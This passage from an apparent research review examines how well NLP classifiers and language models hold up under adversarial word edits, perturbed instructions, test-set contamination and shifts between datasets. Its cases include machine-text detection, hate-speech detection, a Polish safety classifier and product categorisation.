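*Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025) made a cleaner comparison, between instruction-tuned models and the same models without that training, using the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2. It measured how much accuracy fell from ordinary GLUE examples to AdvGLUE++, a successor to AdvGLUE, on sentiment, paraphrase and NLI. The chat models generally lost more points than the base models, the 13B versions generally lost more than the 7B ones, and further fine-tuning on mathematics or programming often increased the drop. This agrees with the T5 and Flan-T5 results from 2024, which also suggested that instruction tuning can make a model easier to attack.

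This evidence has weaknesses that many of these studies share. Asante and colleagues measured robustness by the drop in accuracy on altered text, and the chat models did well on unaltered text, so their accuracy had more room to drop. The same problem affects their finding that compressing a model tends to make it more robust. The test set, AdvGLUE++, may also favour the base models. It came from attacks on Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna, all instruction-tuned models derived from the first LLaMA, and edits that fool one model often work best on closely related models. LLaMA-2's chat versions had both safety training and instruction tuning, so any real difference could come from either.

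Asante and colleagues attribute the chat models' losses to their tendency to follow instructions, which makes them comply with an attack. That would explain a model following a command hidden in the text. It's a less natural explanation for AdvGLUE++, where the edits are mostly misspellings and substituted words that contain no instructions.

Instruction-tuned models have a weak point that ordinary fine-tuned classifiers lack, which is the instruction itself. A damaged instruction can affect every text the model labels. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) attacks the instructions and leaves the texts unchanged. For example, it changes "Evaluate" in "Evaluate the sentiment of the given text" to "Evaluane" or "Estimating". The paper tests Llama 3 8B Instruct and Flan-T5 Large on sentiment, grammatical acceptability and a question-answering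 form of NLI.

On average, the attacks reduced Llama 3's correct answers by 19.2% and Flan-T5's by 5.9%. Flan-T5 was more robust even though it is about a tenth of Llama 3's size. Its tuning included many standard classification datasets, so it may have identified the task from the text to be labelled even when the instruction was unclear. Replacing words reduced correct answers by 17.4% on average, and changing characters reduced them by 7.7%.

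Asking the model to repair the instruction first, and repeating this until the instruction stopped changing, reduced the losses by 44%. A version fine-tuned to make such repairs reduced them by 59%, but Agrawal and colleagues had trained it on similar edits, using altered texts from AdvGLUE and a collection of attacked instructions. Taking the majority answer over several rewordings of the instruction reduced the losses by only 33%.

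A model may also gain robustness from another model's labels. Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, fine-tuned large Pythia models on the predictions of smaller ones. Robustness to AdvGLUE++ and to changes in style transferred much better when both models had training aimed at robustness than when neither did. As with multi-task learning, the larger models gained little robustness when training didn't target it.

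### When a model has already seen the test

Whether a test set is out-of-distribution depends on the model's training data. SNLI is out-of-distribution for BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, but not for a model whose instruction tuning included both datasets. The pre-training data of large language models may also include public test sets with their labels.

T5's pre-training included the labelled tasks of GLUE, one of which is QQP. GLUE-X takes models fine-tuned on MRPC, a small paraphrase dataset, and tests them on Twitter paraphrases and QQP. The three T5 models have the three best scores on this test. T5-Small, with 60 million parameters, scored 71.6, ahead of ELECTRA Large at 70.0 and RoBERTa Large at 65.2. These scores could be called a success for multi-task learning, since training on QQP improved results on QQP, but they aren't evidence of robustness to an unfamiliar source.

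The effect of contamination on a robustness score depends on which texts the model has seen. Suppose that without contamination a model would get 85% on ordinary examples and 70% on altered versions of them. If it has memorised the answers to a randomly chosen fifth of the ordinary examples, and this doesn't help with the altered ones, its accuracy on the ordinary examples rises to 88% and the gap grows from 15 points to 18. If it has instead memorised a fifth of the altered examples, its accuracy on those rises to 76% and the gap shrinks to 9 points. The model looks more fragile in the first case and more robust in the second, although it handles unseen edits equally well in both.

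Researchers can rarely rule out that a model has already seen the data used to evaluate it. Boglioni and colleagues tried two methods for detecting memorised test data. The results were mostly inconclusive, though they suggested that OPT and OLMo2 hadn't memorised the test sets outright. Gupta and colleagues chose Mistral-7B for their prompting experiments partly because its instruction data reportedly left out the standard training sets. With eight or so examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, the model scored below 70% on ordinary NLI and failed most of the NLI challenge sets. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) simply assumes that the models hadn't seen its datasets from new sources.

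Yuan and colleagues conclude that test texts are certain to come from a different source than a large language model's training data only if they date from after that data ends. Making new edits to existing texts is another partial solution. An attack that searches for new edits against each model, or an expert who writes a new contrast set, produces texts that can't have been in the training data, even if the model was trained on the originals.

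These doubts make it hard to say how robust the newest models are. Developers of the leading 2026 models don't appear to have published scores on AdvGLUE or ANLI. OLMo2 32B scored 68.3% on ANLI with two labels in a December 2025 study, but it had only 128 training examples and is much weaker than the leading models. Its score also can't be compared directly with Gupta and colleagues' ANLI scores, which are for three labels.

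*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) compares GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with older classifiers on a related task, deciding which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. The older classifiers were trained for this task, and the test data had corrected labels. The three language models scored within a point of each other and about ten points above the best older classifiers, which scored around 85%. Retraining those classifiers on corrected labels closed about half the gap. The test measured clean accuracy, but the gain from retraining suggests that some of the apparent weakness of fine-tuned classifiers comes from errors in their training data.

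Faulty or disputed labels also limit what a test can show about a very accurate model. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Madaan and colleagues, who found that most of the ordinary NLI examples that language models got "wrong" were ones on which people might disagree too. A strong model's last few points on an older challenge set may therefore measure agreement with particular annotators more than robustness. On NLI with mathematical text, though, the 2025 study found that models still had clear room to improve.

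## Classifiers for moderation and text detection

Disputed labels cause even more trouble for classifiers used in practical tasks, such as flagging hate speech or spotting machine-written essays, because each dataset defines these categories differently. These classifiers also constantly have to handle new sources and odd spellings. Developers need to know whether pooling datasets, or training on a related task first, improves performance on a source absent from training. Few studies test this directly, because many include part of the target source in the pooled data.

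### Detecting machine-written text

*Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa on four benchmarks for telling machine-written text from human writing. IntelLabs consists of academic peer reviews, FAID of student theses and paper abstracts, and MAGE of ten kinds of text from 27 language models. MIRAGE also mixes sources, but its training set has only 500 human texts, each with a version that GPT-3.5 polished.

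The table gives two scores. The first, AUROC, is the probability that the detector ranks a random machine-written text above a random human one, so guessing gives 0.5. The second is the share of machine-written texts that the detector catches when its threshold allows false alarms on 1% of human texts. A university that wants to avoid accusing honest students should care more about the second score.

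| Trained on | IntelLabs | MAGE | FAID | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 1.000 / 99.9% | 0.533 / 3.4% | 0.785 / 34.0% | 0.752 / 26.2% |
| MAGE | 0.931 / 52.9% | 0.982 / 80.1% | 0.718 / 3.8% | 0.787 / 24.2% |
| FAID | 0.949 / 83.2% | 0.551 / 3.5% | 0.997 / 92.4% | 0.828 / 37.5% |
| MIRAGE | 0.995 / 89.1% | 0.605 / 11.9% | 0.920 / 4.2% | 0.976 / 78.4% |

Detectors trained and tested on the same benchmark have an AUROC close to the maximum. Most do much worse on other benchmarks, where AUROC and the detection rate at a strict threshold can also differ widely. The detector trained on MIRAGE has an AUROC of 0.92 on FAID but catches only 4.2% of the machine-written texts at the strict threshold. Even these detection rates are optimistic, because the researchers set each threshold using the labelled test texts, while a university would have to set it in advance.

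They then trained detectors on three pooled benchmarks and tested them on the fourth, after removing training texts that shared a run of 30 tokens with a test text. The table gives AUROC for the detectors balanced across six broad subject areas.

| Unseen benchmark | Pooled, RoBERTa Base | Pooled, RoBERTa Large | Best single source | Trained on this benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 0.970 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
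| MAGE | 0.565 | 0.610 | 0.605 | 0.982 |
| FAID | 0.779 | 0.828 | 0.920 | 0.997 |
| MIRAGE | 0.827 | 0.868 | 0.828 | 0.976 |

The large pooled detector beat the average single-source detector on all four benchmarks, so pooling protects a developer against choosing a bad source. It did not reliably beat the best single-source detector. Its only clear gain, on MIRAGE, disappears when both detectors use the smaller encoder (0.827 against 0.828), and on FAID it did much worse. On MAGE, a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 scored 0.725 without further training, well above every pooled version, probably because MAGE includes text from models of that period.

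MIRAGE was the best single source for each of the other three benchmarks, even though it had by far the least training text. The human and machine versions of its texts cover the same subjects, so a detector can't separate them by topic. That may explain why it transferred so well, though nobody has tested this.

FAID's own detector offers a rough test of multi-task training. Its training included an auxiliary task and a loss that groups similar texts together, and it also uses a database of examples. It scored 95.6% on familiar text, against 93.7% for plain RoBERTa, but only 62.8% on essays from an unseen domain, where RoBERTa scored 72.7%. The two were nearly equal on text from unseen generators. The detectors differ in too many ways to attribute the weaker essay result to the auxiliary task, but the task produced no visible gain on new sources.

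Shen and colleagues trained a detector on nine of MAGE's domains and tested it on the tenth. AUROC still averaged 0.934, but the detector gave 60.4% of the human-written texts at least a 95% probability of being machine-written. It ranked texts within a new domain fairly well, but all its probabilities had shifted upwards, so a fixed threshold would have misclassified most of the human-written texts.

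Meta-learning, one possible remedy, resembles multi-task learning. It treats each source domain as a separate task and looks for starting weights that a few training steps, on ten human-written and ten machine-written texts from a new domain, can turn into a good detector. This raised the average share of machine-written texts caught from 58.8% to 62.5%, and combining the new detector with the original raised it to 69.0%. The 69.0% figure is probably a little high, because the researchers compared several ways of combining the detectors and kept the one that worked best on these same domains. All these tests on new sources used one random seed. On another benchmark, HC3, the adapted detector alone caught less than the original (86.0% against 89.6%).

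Changing the loss function may matter more than adding sources. *DACTYL* compares the standard loss with one that trains the detector to rank machine-written texts above human ones. The standard loss was slightly better on the dataset's own test set. On student essays from outside the dataset, the best standard detector's lowest false alarm rate was 91.41%, while the best ranking-trained detector had a rate of 0.66% and caught almost as many machine-written essays. The difference is large, but it comes from one scenario with one set of essays.

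### Multi-task learning on hate-speech datasets

Yuan and Rizoiu (2022) report the most direct test of multi-task learning on unseen sources in *Detect Hate Speech in Unseen Domains using Multi-Task Learning*, which a journal published in 2025 as *Generalizing Hate Speech Detection Using Multi-Task Learning*. They used eight public datasets and their own PubFigs-L, which contains tweets by American public figures. They trained one BERT encoder on eight of the nine datasets, with a separate output network for each, and tested it on the one left out.

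An unseen dataset has no output network of its own. The better solution was to freeze the encoder and train a new output network on all eight training sets, with every label reduced to "harmful" or "harmless". The table shows macro F1 from the 2022 version, averaged over ten runs. The last column gives the score of the best of eight BERT models, each trained on one dataset.

| Unseen dataset | Multi-task | Best single-dataset BERT (its source) |
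|---|---|---|
| Gab | 0.874 | 0.808 (Reddit) |
| Reddit | 0.846 | 0.838 (Gab) |
| Stormfront | 0.683 | 0.565 (Gab) |
| Davidson | 0.682 | 0.635 (PubFigs-L) |
| HatEval | 0.645 | 0.586 (PubFigs-L) |
| PubFigs-L | 0.618 | 0.566 (Stormfront) |
| Fox | 0.615 | 0.574 (Stormfront) |
| Mandl | 0.531 | 0.596 (PubFigs-L) |
| Waseem | 0.380 | 0.605 (PubFigs-L) |

Multi-task learning did better on seven of the nine datasets, even though the last column reports the best source for each dataset, chosen with hindsight. The best single source to choose in advance would have been PubFigs-L, which averaged 0.595 on the other eight datasets, against 0.657 for multi-task learning.

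This is encouraging, but the experiment lacks an important control, an ordinary BERT with a single output trained on all eight datasets merged. The multi-task model was trained on all eight and each rival on only one, so the benefit may come from the extra data and not from training on separate tasks.

The multi-task model does badly on Waseem, scoring lower than the roughly 0.405 that a classifier would get by labelling every tweet harmless. (Another table gives the multi-task score as 0.50, which is still below the score from the best single source.) Yuan and Rizoiu attribute this to the dataset's unusually specific labels. The model's successes also depend on how closely the datasets are related. Gab and Reddit, which transfer very well to each other, come from the same research project and have the same kind of annotation.

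Training on some of the target dataset helped more than any of this. Multi-task learning scored 0.645 on HatEval when the dataset was unseen and 0.753 when the training data included HatEval's training split.

### When datasets define the label differently

Yuan and Rizoiu reduced all nine datasets to two labels, harmful and harmless. They counted "offensive" tweets in Davidson as harmful, which makes 83% of that dataset harmful, but "profane" tweets in Mandl as harmless. A tweet that swears at nobody in particular could therefore be labelled harmful in one dataset and harmless in the other. A multi-task model with separate output layers can learn both rules, but it may apply the wrong one to an unseen dataset.

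Such a disagreement can look exactly like a lack of robustness. Suppose two sets of guidelines assign different labels to a share $d$ of the texts from a new source. A classifier trained under the first set applies those guidelines correctly to a share $a$ of the new texts. If there are two labels and its mistakes are unrelated to the disagreements, its measured accuracy under the second set is

$$a(1-d) + (1-a)d$$

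With $a = 0.9$ and $d = 0.3$, the result is 66%. A tester would report a loss of 24 points on the new source, although the classifier still applies the old guidelines as accurately as before. Neither adversarial training nor more data labelled under the old guidelines would recover those points.

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, trained a multilingual BERT on OLID, a set of English tweets, where it scored a macro F1 of 0.795. On the English part of MLMA, a hate-speech dataset, it scored 0.431. Switching languages lowered the score by only a further 0.065 for French and 0.177 for Arabic. They argue that the large drop between the English datasets arose because OLID's annotators looked mainly for direct insults and profanity, while MLMA also counts indirect discrimination.

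The explanation is plausible, but Ren and colleagues' experiment measures the combined effect of every difference between the two datasets, including their mix of labels. About a third of OLID is offensive, compared with 88% of MLMA's English test texts, partly because Ren and colleagues counted any label other than "normal" as offensive. On that test set, a classifier that called everything offensive would score 0.469, more than the trained model did. Relabelling a sample of MLMA tweets under OLID's guidelines would isolate the effect of the datasets' different definitions.

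Further training on 500 English MLMA examples, intended to repair the loss, raised the MLMA score to 0.510, but the score on OLID fell to an average of 0.435, with three runs ranging from 0.248 to 0.686. Training on both datasets together gave 0.512 to 0.538 on MLMA and lowered the OLID score by only 3 to 4 points. Joint training is therefore much safer than training on one dataset after another if the classifier must still perform its original task. However, this result doesn't show how well the classifier would handle unseen sources, because half of MLMA was in the training data.

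Merging labels is common. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) combines sixteen datasets and puts hate, offensiveness and abuse under one label, but warns that this simplification affects comparisons between datasets.

Pooling can also hurt when the definitions are broadly similar. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on hate speech in 14 languages, and judged most of the datasets' definitions to be consistent. Compared with training on each language alone, pooling all 14 raised macro F1 by 5 points for Spanish and 4 for German but lowered it by 16 for both Persian and Malay. With 2,000 examples from every language, the Persian score still fell by 13 points. Persian had only 2,060 training examples, so it lost almost none of its own data, and the other languages must have caused most of the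 drop.

Pooling related languages worked better. Every language's score rose or stayed the same, and the average gain was 2.9 points according to the paper's table, but 5.6 according to its text. The researchers grouped languages that transferred well to each other on the same test sets, so some of this gain may come from how they selected the groups. The training pool for each test language also included that language.

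### A Polish safety classifier

In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) pooled public and synthetic data to train a Polish classifier that flags hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. One encoder feeds five outputs. They separately tested two standard changes to the training: giving more weight to rare categories, and averaging the vectors of all word fragments instead of using the vector at the start of the text. For the out-of-distribution test, they used Gadzi Język, a set of 520 harmful prompts.

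| Version | Macro F1, familiar data | Macro F1, Gadzi Język |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.911 | 0.699 |
| More weight on rare categories | 0.914 | 0.656 |
| Averaged vectors | 0.914 | 0.606 |

The rankings are exactly reversed, and Górski and colleagues conclude that developers must select for robustness directly. The table is weak evidence for this. Only four of the 520 prompts are vulgar, yet vulgarity counts for a fifth of the score, and the 95% confidence interval for the original model runs from 0.493 to 0.797. They also chose the original from many candidates because it did well on Gadzi Język. Chance has usually raised the score of a model picked this way a little, so almost any variation will tend to look worse on the same test. On four other Polish benchmarks, the version with extra weight on rare categories did better on one and worse on three, though on one of those three the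 difference was only 0.004.

Unusually, the paper reports such a problem in its own evaluation. Its classifier first seemed to beat Sójka, an existing Polish safety model, scoring 0.699 to Sójka's 0.619. But the researchers had tuned their own classifier's thresholds on part of the benchmark and left Sójka's at the default. When they tuned both, Sójka scored higher, 0.782 to 0.712, though the difference was well within the margin of error.

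The best thresholds for Gadzi Język were useless in practice. Because 505 of its 520 prompts involve crime, the best threshold for crime flagged every safe text as criminal. Thresholds fitted to a balanced set cut false alarms on safe text to 5.5%, but the score on Gadzi Język fell to 0.496.

A check found that 899 of the 900 texts in another benchmark, PL-Guard, were also in the training data. The classifier would have scored 0.997 at detecting unsafe text there. Gadzi Język passed the same check, but the check finds only exact copies. The researchers had written synthetic training examples in the style of Gadzi Język's prompts, and a related version of the classifier scored 16 points lower without them. The classifier's success on this "unseen" source is therefore due in large part to training data made to resemble it.

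The problem of definitions also arises with a third benchmark, BAN-PL, whose labels record whether moderators banned a post from a Polish social network. Many of the posts they allowed are full of insults and swearing. At the thresholds that gave 5.5% false alarms on safe text, the classifier flagged 85.5% of the allowed posts. Sójka, which was trained on Polish texts labelled by volunteers, flagged 23.0% and had a higher F1 score. The task is clearly learnable, but the classifier was trained to detect harmful language, not to predict which posts moderators would ban.

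### Product titles with errors and missing words

Online shops have a milder version of these problems, since sellers misspell and shorten product titles. In *From Confusion to Clarity*, Gupta, Giri and Talur (2026) sorted products from the Indian shop Flipkart into 351 categories. They compared two fine-tuned encoders with Qwen3-32B, a language model they did not fine-tune but gave candidate categories and written rules for telling similar ones apart. They then altered the test titles in nine ways. The scores are macro F1 in per cent, calculated from the clean scores and the reported losses.

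| Test titles | ModernBERT | RoBERTa | Qwen3 with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 80.0 | 81.7 | 76.7 |
| Spelling errors | 77.0 | 79.7 | 74.7 |
| Words replaced to fit the context | 51.0 | 70.7 | 69.7 |
| Translated into German and back | 58.0 | 70.7 | 74.7 |
| Cut to the first four to eight words | 23.0 | 38.7 | 58.7 |
| Average over all nine changes | 62.6 | 72.4 | 71.8 |

The paper stresses the losses, which average 5 points for Qwen3, 9 for RoBERTa and 17 for ModernBERT. But RoBERTa had the higher score on seven of the nine altered test sets. Most of its average loss comes from the shortened titles, some of which may no longer contain enough information to identify the category. Ordinary typing errors did little harm to any of the three models.

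The stronger argument for the language model is that it did better when training data was scarce or mislabelled. With only a tenth of the examples, Qwen3 scored 70.2 on unaltered titles and RoBERTa scored 31.8. With a fifth of the training labels wrong, Qwen3 scored 72.1 and RoBERTa 61.0.

None of these classifiers was trained on a second labelled dataset, so the study can't show whether pooling datasets would help. The choice of pre-trained encoder mattered mainly on altered titles. ModernBERT and RoBERTa scored within 2 points of each other on clean titles, but ModernBERT, the newer encoder, scored about 10 points lower on altered ones. Doubling the training data from the same source raised RoBERTa's scores on both clean and altered titles, but its relative drop from clean to altered stayed at about 11%.

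### False alarms in ordinary traffic

Applied studies can also measure how a classifier behaves when the thing it looks for is rare, which balanced test sets hide. Precision, the share of flags that are right, depends on the share $\pi$ of texts that are harmful. If the classifier catches a share $t$ of harmful texts and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

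With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, precision is 95% when half of the texts are harmful but only 36% when 3% are.

The proportion of harmful prompts in the test data can reverse a comparison between classifiers. On a translated benchmark where 44% of the prompts are harmful, Górski and colleagues found that HerBERT-PL-Guard, a rival Polish model, beat Sójka with an F1 score of 0.816 against 0.475. On real user traffic, where only a few per cent of the prompts were harmful, Sójka's developers had reported 77.7% precision for their own model and 31.6% for HerBERT-PL-Guard. The texts and labelling rules also differed, so the proportion of harmful prompts may not explain the whole reversal.

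Yuan and Rizoiu saw the same effect with multi-task learning. They used a classifier trained on the eight public datasets to label 305,235 tweets by public figures, then sent crowdworkers every tweet it had flagged and an equal number it had passed. The workers judged only 2,364 of the 20,327 tweets harmful, even though the tie-breaking rules favoured "harmful", so at most a quarter of the flags were correct.

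A later version, also trained on these new labels, still seemed to rely on a shortcut. Among the left-leaning figures, it flagged the congresswoman Ilhan Omar most often, and the words "muslim" and "muslims" appeared 438 times in her flagged tweets. The researchers suspect that the model misclassified many of these tweets, treating talk about Islam as hostility towards it.
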